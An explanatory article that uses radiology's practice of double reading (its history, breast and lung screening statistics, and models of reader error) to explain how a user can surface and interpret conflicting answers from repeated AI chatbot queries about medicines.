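# Double reading in radiology as a model for showing users where repeated AI answers disagree

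## What is double reading, and how could it apply to AI answers?

In double reading, two readers interpret the same medical image, or one reader interprets it on two occasions. Radiologists use it mainly in screening, where a programme examines large numbers of people without symptoms and may have only one set of images to go on. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) described double reading of every examination as the recommended practice for mammograms, which are breast X-rays.

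One radiologist may pass a woman's mammogram as normal while a second, who has not seen that verdict, marks a small area as suspicious. This is called a discordant reading, and the programme must then decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the programme studied in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, screening found 148 cancers, 31 of them only after the radiologists had resolved a discordant reading.

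A user can run a similar check on an AI chatbot. Suppose someone took 650 mg of Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller paracetamol, at eight in the morning and asks a chatbot whether it's all right to take another dose now. The chatbot answers yes, but when the person asks again in the same words in a new chat, it answers no. The question comes from *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test of language models on over-the-counter medicines.

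An AI tool can give very different answers to the same prompt. For *User Beware*, a case series on doses for patients with kidney impairment, users gave six AI tools the same prompt three times. The recommended daily maintenance dose varied by an average of 469% for ChatGPT and 50% for OpenEvidence, a tool specialised in the medical literature. A doctor or pharmacist can look up the dose and discard the wrong answer, but a lay user, meaning someone without the knowledge or means to check, can't tell which answer is right. Radiology has more than seventy years of experience with conflicting readings, but it is unclear how much of it applies to lay users.

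### How radiologists came to read films twice

The practice grew out of mass chest X-raying for tuberculosis in the 1940s. As Lysen recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023), the US veterans' administration wanted to know which type of chest film was best at finding the disease. Technicians X-rayed everyone in one veterans' institution in four different ways, and five expert readers interpreted each set of films separately. No type of film came out ahead, but the readers differed widely. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, reported that from the same 1,256 full-size films, one reader picked out 50 people as showing signs of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. Individual readers were also inconsistent. All five read the full-size films again two to three months later, and one of them, "reader N", had missed on the first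 reading 22% of the cases that the same reader marked as positive on the second.

The San Francisco radiologist Henry Garland followed this up. His paper *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949) gave the two figures that radiologists still repeat: readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. *Observations on the Results of Multiple Readings of Chest Films* (Felson, Morgan and colleagues, 1973) gives both figures as shares of the abnormal films. Across all films, including normal ones, readers disagreed with one another less than 5% of the time. The two rates are compatible. For example, if 100 films in a batch of 1,000 are abnormal, and two readers differ on 30 of those and on no others, they disagree on 30% of the abnormal films and 3% of the batch.

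Geijer and Geijer's *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (2018) quotes the 1947 report on the veterans' films, which already recommended that at least two interpreters read every survey film independently. Yerushalmy tested the idea in 1950 under the name "dual reading", meaning a second interpretation, completely separate in time from the first, by another observer or the same one. By Lysen's account, Yerushalmy found that the second reading reduced errors rather than adding to them, and argued that a missed case costs far more than an extra reading. Felson and colleagues summarise the same research less favourably, saying that rereading reduced the number of diseased films that readers passed as normal but increased the number of normal films they marked as diseased.

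Few services adopted double reading. In 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that Britain still neglected second readings, nearly nine years after the first paper on the problem. One exception was pneumoconiosis, the dust disease of coal miners' lungs, for which Felson and colleagues note that British doctors had long used multiple readings routinely. Lysen offers several explanations for the slow uptake, which she says are partly speculative. A second reading could almost double the workload, and it raised the awkward question of who was fit to read X-rays. The Dutch tuberculosis researcher Griep reported in 1955 that two inexperienced readers working as a pair could match the error level of two experienced ones, and survey organisers were looking for cheaper staff. Radiologists, whose own fallibility had just become public, defended diagnosis as the work of medical specialists.

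Lysen thinks another, more fundamental reason was that the experiments did not resemble radiologists' actual work. The statistics of dual reading assumed that the second reading was independent of the first. In 1960 researchers at the UK's National Coal Board proposed that one medical officer read each film twice and another read it once. But doctors tended to remember films they had seen before, especially doubtful ones, even several months later. Researchers also began to study joint discussion of difficult films, which seemed to reduce inconsistencies better than separate readings by different observers. Radiologists already collaborated informally in this way in their departments.

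### The forms in use now

Double reading has since become common, but its use varies. In a survey that Geijer and Geijer cite, Norwegian radiologists reported double reading a third of all their studies. Some other departments have no double reading between fully qualified colleagues.

The second reader may be a peer of the first or a sub-specialist, such as a radiologist who works only on the brain or the chest. In studies, sub-specialists change a large share of the reports they review, but Geijer and Geijer point out that these studies often treated the sub-specialist's reading as correct, which may have inflated the count. Some programmes only set a minimum level of expertise. In the Japanese health checks described in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, two physicians interpret every chest film and at least one must be an expert.

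Programmes also differ on whether the second reader sees the first result or reads independently, without seeing it (a "blinded" reading). Second readers saw the first result in NELSON, a trial of CT scanning for lung cancer, according to a trade-press report, Health Imaging's *Radiology*. Seeing the earlier result saves effort, but it can lead the second reader to repeat a mistake. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a classification of 1,269 radiological errors in which 6% came from uncritical reliance on a previous report.

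When the two readings conflict, the simplest rule is to recall the person if either reading is positive. Further tests then determine which reader was right, but more people have to undergo them. The Vermont radiologist Harvey said in an interview that CancerNetwork published that this rule inevitably raises the recall rate. The alternative is arbitration, in which a third reader, a panel or a discussion between the original two readers settles the disagreement. Radiologists usually call such a discussion consensus. NELSON combined the methods by having the first reader look again, then having the two readers try to agree, and leaving any remaining disagreements to a third experienced radiologist. Geijer and Geijer also list "pseudo-arbitration", in which the third reader reads the image without knowing there is a dispute, and that reading serves as the casting vote.

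A US survey of coal miners in the early 1970s used arbitration on a large scale. Felson and colleagues describe how a local physician, the A reader, graded each miner's film for pneumoconiosis, and then a B reader, a radiologist with long experience of the disease, read it too. If A and B differed on the main grades, a C reader at a different institution from B's read the film. The C reader received both earlier readings without knowing who had made which. A and B disagreed on about a quarter of 55,730 films. C agreed with B on about 70% of those and with A on about 24%. The programme took C's reading as final, although Felson and colleagues conceded that it was not necessarily the valid one, since experts so often disagreed among themselves.

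### A discrepancy is not yet an error

Brady argues that calling a reading an "error" implies that the correct answer is beyond dispute and that the radiologist should have reached it. Much of radiology does leave room for dispute, because a report is an opinion formed by weighing evidence, and conscientious readers can reasonably differ over a faint shadow. An interpretive error is commonly defined as a reading that differs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers, a definition Brady considers loose. Tissue from surgery or autopsy sometimes proves a diagnosis right or wrong, but errors aren't usually judged that way. For many of the cases without such proof, Brady prefers the word "discrepancy".

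When two readers disagree about a mammogram, the first may have missed a cancer, the second may have raised a false alarm, or the image may support either view. The disagreement alone does not show which. Yerushalmy had the same problem in 1947 when comparing types of film. If one film of a person's chest looked positive and another negative, and both deserved equal weight, the person's status was undetermined. More readings could resolve some of these cases, but not all.

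The distinction also applies to AI answers. Two replies may differ only in wording, or in how much caution they advise, with no mistake in either. Two replies can also conflict and both be wrong. For example, the Tylenol question doesn't give the current time, so it supports neither a flat yes nor a flat no. *Can I Take Another Dose?* allows for this by permitting a third answer, "ambiguous". Agreement doesn't establish that an answer is right, either. The same test scores consistency separately from accuracy, because a model can give one wrong answer every time.

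### Why one question gets different answers

A person who reads the same film twice may read it differently because they are tired the second time or look at a different corner first. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, gives different answers to the same question because the software builds each answer from random draws. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. An answer drawn this way is called a sample. Each token depends on the text so far, so one early draw can change everything after it.

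Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is exp(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of that same expression over all candidate tokens. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores, so the front-runner wins nearly every time. A high temperature flattens them. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model's answer hangs on a single token, and that at temperature 1 "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40%:

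| Temperature | Chance of "yes" | Chance that two samples conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 46% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% |

The scores and the correct answer are the same in every row, so lowering the temperature makes conflicts rarer without making "yes" more likely to be correct. In practice, answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can decide a near-tie between two tokens. Chatbots that search the web may also retrieve different pages on different tries.

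How much answers vary depends on the model and on what counts as a difference. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) covers clinical agents, programs that work through a patient's record and order tests, drugs and referrals. It ran a small model five times on identical inputs at a temperature of 0.7. In all 43 groups of runs that involved orders, the set of orders changed from run to run, and in 28 of them a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested changed. Larger models can look much steadier. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested two widely used chatbots on 15 questions about bird flu, asked 30 times each in the original wording and in five rephrasings, and found the answers highly consistent overall. It measured consistency with sentence embeddings, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings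 lie close together. Two long answers to a question about a dose could score as nearly identical even if they gave different doses, though the dose may be the only part that matters.

### Four working parts

Double reading takes many forms, but all of them need a second source, a comparison of the two results, a flag that draws attention to any difference, and someone who can settle it.

A lay user can easily get a second answer by asking the chatbot again. This is like one radiologist reading a film twice rather than two radiologists each reading it, because both answers come from the same model with the same training. Starting a new chat does avoid the Coal Board's problem of doctors remembering the film, as long as the chatbot keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

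Chatbot answers are harder to compare than readings in a screening programme. Radiologists there record a fixed category, such as "recall" or "no recall", so spotting a mismatch takes no medical training. Chatbots reply in paragraphs, so the user has to read both answers and work out whether they differ in substance, unless software does so first. *Can I Take Another Dose?* uses software to reduce every reply to yes, no or ambiguous.

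Whether users are told that repeated AI answers disagree depends on the product. The miners' survey routinely sent every major disagreement to a C reader. An ordinary chatbot user sees one answer and learns of a conflict only by asking again. A developer could instead have the system sample several answers in the background and show a disagreement flag, a notice that the answers conflict.

The user does not have the fourth part, arbitration. Sampling more answers can produce a majority, and *Can I Take Another Dose?* takes the most common of five answers as final. This resembles pseudo-arbitration, except that every vote comes from the same model. A pharmacist could settle the Tylenol question in a minute, and the printed label might too, but the user has to find them.

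## How many mistakes does double reading catch, and how many pass both readers?

Norway's breast screening programme records each radiologist's assessment of a mammogram before the two confer, so its data can be used to count how often one reader caught what the other had passed. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) used these records to follow 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017. Two radiologists independently gave each breast a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both gave only 1s, the result was negative. If either gave a 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the two discussed the case and brought in a third radiologist if they could not agree. They then either recalled the woman for further tests or dismissed the case, and dismissed cases also count as negative.

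Screening found 3,024 cancers. For 697 of them, or 23%, one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. A radiologist working alone would still have found some of the 697, so 23% is not the increase from adding a second reader. The paper does not report whether the two readers contributed equally. If they did, each would have found about 2,675 cancers alone, and adding the other raised the total by about 13%. The gain was smaller in the Spanish programme in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, where double reading found 148 cancers and single reading would have found 137. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant.

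The cancers that only one Norwegian reader marked were also less advanced on average. Their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those both readers marked, and 25% were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), compared with 16%. Screening aims to find cancer early, but *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that some small, slow-growing cancers would never have troubled the woman. Counting the extra cancers can therefore overstate the benefit of the second reading.

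Within two years, doctors also diagnosed 911 interval cancers, which are cancers found between a screening round that did not detect them and the next round. Both readers had passed 735 of the women with these cancers as normal. The radiologists had discussed and dismissed another 117, and the remaining 59 had gone for further tests that found no cancer.

### Why most discordant readings are false alarms

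The same records show how often a discordant reading led to a cancer diagnosis. The paper gives the counts of women recalled and dismissed, and the totals and last column below are calculated from its figures.

| Who marked the examination | Recalled | Dismissed | Total | Cancers found at that screening | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 8,810 | 27,008 | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% |
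| Both readers | 10,970 | 3,234 | 14,204 | 2,327 | 16.4% |

Both readers passed the other 437,096 examinations. About 2% of discordant readings led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 16% of the examinations that both readers marked.

Such a ratio is normal when the disease is rare, even if the readers are good. The readers disagreed on 23% of the women in whom screening found cancer and on about 7% of the others, so disagreement was three times as common among women with a detected cancer. But there were 160 women without a detected cancer for each woman with one, so that group had 35,121 discordant readings, compared with 697 among women with a detected cancer.

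Both readers tend to see obvious cancers, so they disagree mostly about faint or ambiguous findings, and most faint shadows are harmless. In a study of 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands, about three quarters of the extra women whom the second reader recalled had findings in the category for unclear images that need more work-up, compared with 62% of the first reader's recalls. Coolen and colleagues give as a possible explanation that both readers see the obvious cancers.

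The threshold for a positive reading also matters. A Norwegian radiologist could trigger a discussion with a score that meant "probably benign". The Dutch programme counted a reading as positive only if the radiologist would recall the woman, and it recalled every woman whom either reader marked. The Dutch second readers added 612 recalls, of which 82 led to a cancer diagnosis and 530 were false alarms. The yield was 13%, compared with 2% in Norway, although both programmes screened for the same disease with the same kind of image.

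Norway's screening programme can use a low threshold because a discordant reading leads only to a discussion between radiologists. Recalling every woman marked by either reader would have sent 50,022 women for further tests, about 10% of those screened. After discussion, the programme recalled 19,780, or 4%. The radiologists dismissed three quarters of the discordant cases and found cancer in 8% of the women they recalled from that group.

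### The cases that radiologists discussed and dismissed

Some of the dismissed women already had cancer or developed it soon afterwards. Of the 27,008 women who were dismissed after their readers disagreed, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed by the end of the next screening round, 97 with interval cancers and 243 at the next screening. Among the women whom both readers had passed, about 0.5% were diagnosed over the same period.

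Martiniussen and colleagues compared all dismissed women, including those both readers had marked, with women both readers had passed. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high among the dismissed women. The odds of a cancer at the next screening were 2.8 times as high. So a reader's suspicion still carried some information even when it was dismissed after discussion. They suggest an extra screening one year after a dismissal, but acknowledge that this could mean more false alarms and more work.

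The radiologists may have dismissed fewer than 340 visible cancers, because the analysis matched women rather than spots on an image. The later cancer may have been somewhere else, even in the other breast. An earlier Norwegian review, which the paper cites, looked at interval cancers in women whom the programme had recalled and cleared. The finding that prompted the recall turned out to be the cancer in only 43% of them. A woman whose breasts are hard to read, or who is already at higher risk, could also receive more suspicious marks and later develop an unrelated tumour.

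### Estimating what both readers missed

No programme can directly count the cancers that both readers miss, because people whom both readers pass are not sent for further tests. But we can calculate how many such cancers to expect if the readers erred independently, meaning that when one reader missed a cancer, the other was no more likely to miss it.

Suppose the images show *N* cancers, reader A finds a share *a* of them and reader B a share *b*. With independent errors, the cancers fall into four groups:

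- both readers find *N* × *a* × *b*
- only A finds *N* × *a* × (1 − *b*)
- only B finds *N* × (1 − *a*) × *b*
- neither finds *N* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Multiplying the "only A" group by the "only B" group gives the same product as multiplying "both" by "neither". The unknown number therefore follows from the three known ones:

missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

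Martiniussen and colleagues do not make this estimate, but their counts allow an upper limit. Both readers marked 2,327 of the cancers that screening found, and only one reader marked another 697. If the readers missed cancers independently, the number both missed should be about the number only the first reader marked, times the number only the second marked, divided by 2,327. The paper does not divide the 697 between first and second readers, but an even split gives the largest result, 348.5 × 348.5 / 2,327, or about 52 cancers. A split of 500 and 197 would give about 42.

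The interval cancers suggest a higher number of shared misses. Many of the 735 that followed two normal readings must have grown after the screening or been invisible on the images, so they were not reading mistakes. But the paper cites reviews in which radiologists re-examined the earlier images and found 20–25% of interval cancers visible there. At that rate, both readers missed 147 to 184 of the 735 cancers when they could have seen them, about three times the limit for independent errors.

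The comparison depends heavily on what counts as visible. The 20–25% figure comes from Houssami and Hunter's *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (2017), which lists reviews that classed between 14% and 31% of interval cancers as missed. Houssami and Hunter warn that reviewers who know a cancer followed are more likely to call the earlier images positive. For Norway's own programme, *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) used the judgements of panels of five radiologists, who saw both the earlier images and those from the diagnosis. The panels found obvious abnormalities on the earlier images for 28% of 788 invasive interval cancers and minor ones for another 32%.

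British reviews have produced lower figures for clear mistakes. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (2026) classed 13% as missed in its own group of patients and gave a rate of about 20% for the UK programme. In *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* (2025), reviewers classed 59% of 476 interval cancers as visible on the earlier images, but rated only 5% as suspicious. Most of these reviews are well above the 7% threshold for the Norwegian comparison (52 of 735), but the strictest definition, with its 5%, falls below it. On that definition, the interval cancers alone would not rule out independent errors.

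Besides interval cancers, readers can miss slower-growing tumours that may cause no symptoms and turn up at the next screening. The Norwegian programme found 1,650 cancers at the next screening in women whom both readers had previously passed. In the study by Tsuruda and colleagues, panels saw obvious abnormalities on the earlier images for 22% of such cancers, and the same share of 1,650 would be about 360 more. With all 1,650 included, a limit of 52 would hold only if no more than about 2% of the cancers passed by both readers were visible mistakes. Some missed tumours may never surface, so even this count could be too low.

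One bias works in the opposite direction, because the 697 includes only cancers that the programme confirmed after recall. It leaves out tumours that one reader marked but that were dismissed in discussion. Even if all 394 cancers later found in the dismissed women had been correctly marked, the limit would rise only from 52 to about 113, which is still below the 147 to 184 from interval cancers alone. Some of the marks were probably on something else, so the true increase is probably smaller.

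English data suggest the same thing and record each reader's decision. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women whose second readers reported not seeing the first result. Of these women, 6,856 had a cancer diagnosed at that screening, before the next one or at the next one. Both readers had wanted to recall 3,251 of them, only the first reader 262 and only the second 418. If the readers' errors were independent, both would have missed about 34 cancers. Both passed 2,925 women who were later diagnosed. England screens every three years, so most of those tumours may not have been visible at the time, but if just over 1% were visible, both readers would have missed 34.

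### Human errors are correlated too

The Dutch study *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) avoids much of the hindsight problem because radiographers, the staff who take the images, marked the missed cancers at the time. Two radiographers examined each of 106,093 mammograms before two radiologists read it without knowing the radiographers' opinion. The radiographers marked 713 examinations that the radiologists did not refer for tests. On review, radiologists referred 122 of those women, and 36 of the 122 had cancer. Referring all 713 would have caught another 28 cancers, most of which later appeared as interval cancers.

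The radiographers marked 64 cancers that the pair of radiologists missed, while the second radiologist added only 37 to those the first had found. The second radiologists were not fully blinded, which probably made them agree with the first more often, and the radiographers also raised many false alarms. Even so, readers can evidently see some cancers that two experts have missed.

Other studies tested readers on images whose true findings the researchers had established separately, and Geijer and Geijer list several in their review. If a finding counts when either reader reports it, two independent readers who each find a share *s* of the findings should together find 1 − (1 − *s*)². The last column below, which is not from the review, applies this formula to four of the studies.

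| Images and target | One reader found | Two readers found | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI of the breast | 80% | 91% | 96% |
| CT of the chest, small nodules (low-dose scans) | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| CT of the chest, small nodules (a separate study) | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Chest X-ray, lung cancer | 33% | 46% | 55% |

In all four studies the second reader helped, but by 5 to 12 percentage points less than if the two readers' misses had been independent. Some of the studies were small, and the nodules in the two CT studies came from only 9 and 20 patients. Still, every study found a shortfall, and that result doesn't depend on anyone deciding years later whether a shadow should have been obvious.

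These are correlated errors, meaning that the readers fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Errors are correlated whenever some cases are harder than others, even if neither reader copies the other. Suppose a batch of images contains 1,000 cancers, of which every radiologist finds 900 and each radiologist independently has a 40% chance of finding any one of the remaining 100. On average, both readers will find 916 cancers, each will find 24 that the other misses, and both will miss 36. Given only the counts of cancers that one or both readers found, the independence formula predicts that fewer than one cancer was missed by both.

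The estimate that Norwegian readers missed 52 cancers comes from a formula that treats every cancer as equally easy to find. Most of the cancers that screening did find were fairly visible, and a reader's record on those is a poor guide to the same reader's chances of finding a tumour hidden in dense tissue. This difference in difficulty is a reason to distrust the estimate, and it is also the most likely explanation of why the true number is higher.

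Radiologists can miss a cancer by not noticing it or by noticing it and judging it harmless, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*. A second radiologist who reads the scan separately has a fair chance of catching a cancer the first didn't notice. A second reading is less likely to help when a tumour looks benign, because two radiologists trained on the same criteria may both dismiss it for the same reason. In that case, their agreement is little more reliable than one radiologist's opinion.

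### Why the rates differ so much between programmes

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 centres in England. The second reader alone detected 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers found by screening. This percentage is not comparable with Norway's 23%, which counts cancers that only one reader marked, whether the first or the second.

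*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer match, using records of 1.1 million women from the same English trial. When second readers could not see the first reader's result, screening found 3,355 cancers. First readers had marked 3,066 of them and second readers 3,226. If every cancer was marked by at least one reader, exactly one reader marked 418 of them, or 12%. That is still about half the Norwegian share. One likely reason is that Norwegian readers marked doubtful findings more often. They disagreed on 7.4% of all examinations, compared with 3.6% for these English readers.

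Arbitration also reduced false alarms in the English cohort. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone whom either reader marked would have raised this to 6.19%. After arbitration, the rate was 4.08%. English double reading therefore found more cancers than a single reader while recalling fewer women. The Dutch programme that Coolen and colleagues studied had no arbitration, and its second reading raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%.

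Audits of single British services found even smaller shares of discordant cancers. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) counted 57 discordant cases among 670 cancers (8.5%) at King's College Hospital in London. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) found that 128 of 3,516 cancers (3.6%) in the service covering Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire came from arbitrated cases.

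Disagreements in Garnett's service were about as useful to examine as those in Norway, although they accounted for a smaller share of the cancers that screening found. Garnett's service arbitrated 5,635 cases, called 27% of the women for assessment and found the 128 cancers among them. That is 2.3% of all arbitrated cases, slightly more than in Norway, where radiologists recalled 25% of discordant cases.

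#### Whether the second reader sees the first result

Second readers are more likely to agree with a first reader's recall when they can see it, which hides some disagreements. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers disagreed with 39% of the first reader's recalls when they could not see them and with 33% when they could. Seeing a "normal" verdict had no similar effect. At a woman's first screening, a second reader had about a 2.3% chance of recalling her after the first reader had passed her, whether or not that verdict was visible.

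When a second reader agrees with a doubtful recall, the woman usually goes for tests without arbitration. Cooper and colleagues found that cancer was present in 22.1% of recalled women when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's verdict and in 20.6% when the second reader was not, while cancer detection rates barely differed. Some of the difference in recalls may come from the centres rather than the blinding, because first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reading was blinded.

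Blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision appears to matter more when there is no arbitration. In a Dutch comparison that Cooper and colleagues cite, blinded double reading found 83% of cancers and unblinded double reading found 76%. In the English cohort of 805,206 women, only 12 of the 33 centres blinded the second reader, according to AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* The cohort's disagreement rate therefore understates how often two readers would have differed if they had worked independently.

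#### Who the readers are

The value of a second reading also depends on how good the readers are. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, individual radiologists reading alone found between 51.5% and 75.0% of cancers. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 cancers that double reading added. Length of experience did not explain the differences, although all eight had at least three years of screening experience.

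Junior readers also rely on senior ones. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from north-east Scotland, where second readers start out blinded to the first reader's opinion but can choose to see it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Agreement between pairs of readers ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Pairs that agreed more gave the arbitrator less work but did not find measurably more or fewer cancers, so high agreement was not a sign of good reading.

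An inexperienced team may produce more disagreements. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) compares two one-year periods at a Scottish clinic that double-reads all its mammograms, including those of women with symptoms. There were 36 discrepancies in 4,654 mammograms when the team was experienced, and 92 in 3,738 when more readers were new. The rate more than tripled, though other things may have changed in the five years between the periods.

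#### What the readers are looking at

Earlier images make it easier for readers to agree. Quinn and colleagues found that readers disagreed on 6.4% of women at their first screening and 2.8% of women who had been screened before, whose earlier mammograms were usually available for comparison. Both rates are low mainly because most women are healthy and their mammograms look normal. Readers disagreed on 10% of women who were diagnosed with cancer at that screening or by the next. Pairs that included a reader with a high recall rate also disagreed more, apparently because such readers recall different healthy women.

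Discrepancy rates vary even more outside screening, from 0.4% to 22% across the 46 studies in Geijer and Geijer's review, which excludes work solely on mammography or screening. At the low end, specialists in brain imaging rechecked 1,081 head scans from routine emergency work and found four clinically significant errors. At the high end, specialists at a children's hospital reviewed 773 cases that other doctors had referred to them and had major disagreements with 22% of the original reports.

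Much of the remaining variation comes from how studies define a discrepancy. In one reviewed study of 512 scans of patients with abdominal injuries, the second reader differed from the report in 30% of cases, which is above the review's headline range, but the difference changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. The way scans are selected can also inflate the rate. In a Norwegian study of abdominal scans, second readers made clinically important changes to 14% of reports, but the first readers had chosen which scans to send for a second opinion and had probably picked the difficult ones.

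Lung screening is the clearest case of a second reading adding little. Wang, van Klaveren and colleagues (2012), in *No benefit for consensus double reading at baseline screening for lung cancer*, compared single and double reading for 7,557 people in the NELSON trial. Reviewers later judged that 74 lung cancers had been detectable on the first scans. Single reading found 71 of them and double reading found 73, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.50). The second readers found 19% more nodules, small spots that may or may not be cancer, but these hardly changed anyone's result.

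Under this design, a second reader could change few results. Software measured the volume of each nodule, and a person's result depended on the most worrying one. A nodule that the first reader had overlooked was usually smaller than one already recorded, so adding it usually didn't change the result. The second readers could also see the first reader's result. The first readers had missed only three detectable cancers, so the second readers could have caught at most three more.

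The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. According to Health Imaging, the researchers said they would have needed more than 80,000 participants to show a statistically significant effect. They still recommended against double reading, because of its cost. A radiologist reading 30 scans a day would need 253 working days for the second readings alone.

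## What is gained when the same radiologist reads twice?

A clinic with only one qualified radiologist can still have its images read twice if that radiologist rereads them later. Maskell mentions this in *The practice of radiology needs to change* as a possible alternative to independent review by a second person. It is also radiology's closest equivalent to asking one chatbot the same question again.

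A second reading by the same radiologist corrects a mistake only if the radiologist does not repeat it. Someone who missed a spot through a lapse of attention will probably not miss it again, but someone who habitually mistakes that kind of spot for a blood vessel probably will. The benefit therefore depends on how much of a reader's error varies between readings.

### How often readers contradict themselves

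The veterans' films of the 1940s gave an early measure of how inconsistent a single reader can be. Reader N marked 59 people's full-size films as suggestive of tuberculosis. Among the same people's films in the three cheaper formats, N missed 27% of the 35 mm films, 30% of the small stereoscopic films and 24% of the paper prints. N's two readings of the same full-size films had produced a miss rate nearly as high, 22%. Yerushalmy concluded that the misses on the cheaper formats largely reflected N's own inconsistency.

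Garland's figures for abnormal films similarly show 20% disagreement with oneself and 30% with others, so much of what looks like a difference of opinion between two readers could also arise between two readings by one of them. Felson and colleagues note that the figures applied to judging a lesion's significance as well as spotting it, and that readers became less consistent as the number of categories or terms for describing lesions grew. Lysen describes how even a group of highly experienced radiologists kept arriving at the same degree of variability when they read and reread a set of survey films, a result that researchers at the time called "baffling".

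This inconsistency also makes rereading useful. If N had missed exactly the same films both times, the second reading would have found nothing new. In the early research that Felson and colleagues summarise, rereading led to fewer missed cases but more false alarms, whether the same reader or a different one did it.

Rereading cannot correct some mistakes because the problem is in the image itself. In the veterans' study, four of the five readers saw person 542's lesion on the full-size film, three saw it on the 35 mm film, and none saw it on the paper print. Radiologists who later reviewed the films agreed that the case was positive and attributed the misses to the physical properties of the film or the person's positioning. Rereading the paper print, or giving it to a sixth expert, would probably have produced another reading of "normal".

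### Three parts of a reader's variation

*Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images* (Metz and Shen, 1992) puts these different kinds of error into one model. The model treats a reading as a number for how suspicious an image looks to the reader. Abnormal images get higher numbers on average, but errors occur because some healthy people's images look more suspicious than some sick people's.

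The model measures the spread of the numbers by their variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean, and splits it into three uncorrelated parts:

- *C*, the part that all readers share, because some images look more suspicious than others to everyone
- *R*, the part peculiar to one reader, who consistently finds a certain image more or less suspicious than colleagues do
- *E*, the random part, which changes each time the same reader looks at the same image

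The paper print of person 542 would contribute to *C*. Some radiologists tend to be better at detecting particular types of lesion, as Lysen mentions, and this tendency is an example of *R*.

Suppose several readings of each image are averaged. High and low random errors partly cancel, and so do the peculiarities of different readers, but a feature that misleads everyone stays in the average. With *r* readers and *n* readings in total, divided equally among them, the variance that remains is:

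new variance = *C* + *R*/*r* + *E*/*n*

If one reader reads twice, *r* is 1 and *n* is 2, so only the random part shrinks. If two readers read once each, *r* and *n* are both 2, so the reader-specific part shrinks too.

Accuracy in this model is the distance between the average normal and the average abnormal image, divided by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Averaging leaves the distance unchanged and reduces the standard deviation. Accuracy therefore rises by this factor:

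new accuracy / old accuracy = √(old variance / new variance)

The prediction is exact only if the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the readers are equivalent. Metz and Shen used computer simulations and mammogram readings from five radiologists to check a more practical case, in which readers choose from a limited set of confidence grades. Averaging those grades produced similar gains.

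### Six radiologists, 529 films, six readings each

*Observer variation and the performance accuracy gained by averaging ratings of abnormality* (Swensson, 2000) provides data for directly comparing rereading with adding readers. Six radiologists each rated 529 chest films six times, using continuous scales for the likelihood of five abnormalities, including nodules, rib fractures and pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). This gave 36 ratings per film for each abnormality.

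Averaging one radiologist's six ratings improved accuracy by 25%. Averaging one rating from each of the six radiologists improved it by 34%, and averaging all 36 ratings improved it by 48%. Repeated readings by one person thus gave nearly three quarters of the gain from single readings by six people.

These percentages are improvements in a rescaled version of the area under the ROC curve, not in the number of films read correctly. The area is the chance that a random abnormal film gets a higher rating than a random normal one. If a reader starts with an 80% chance, a 25% improvement in the rescaled measure raises it to about 85%, and a 48% improvement raises it to about 89%.

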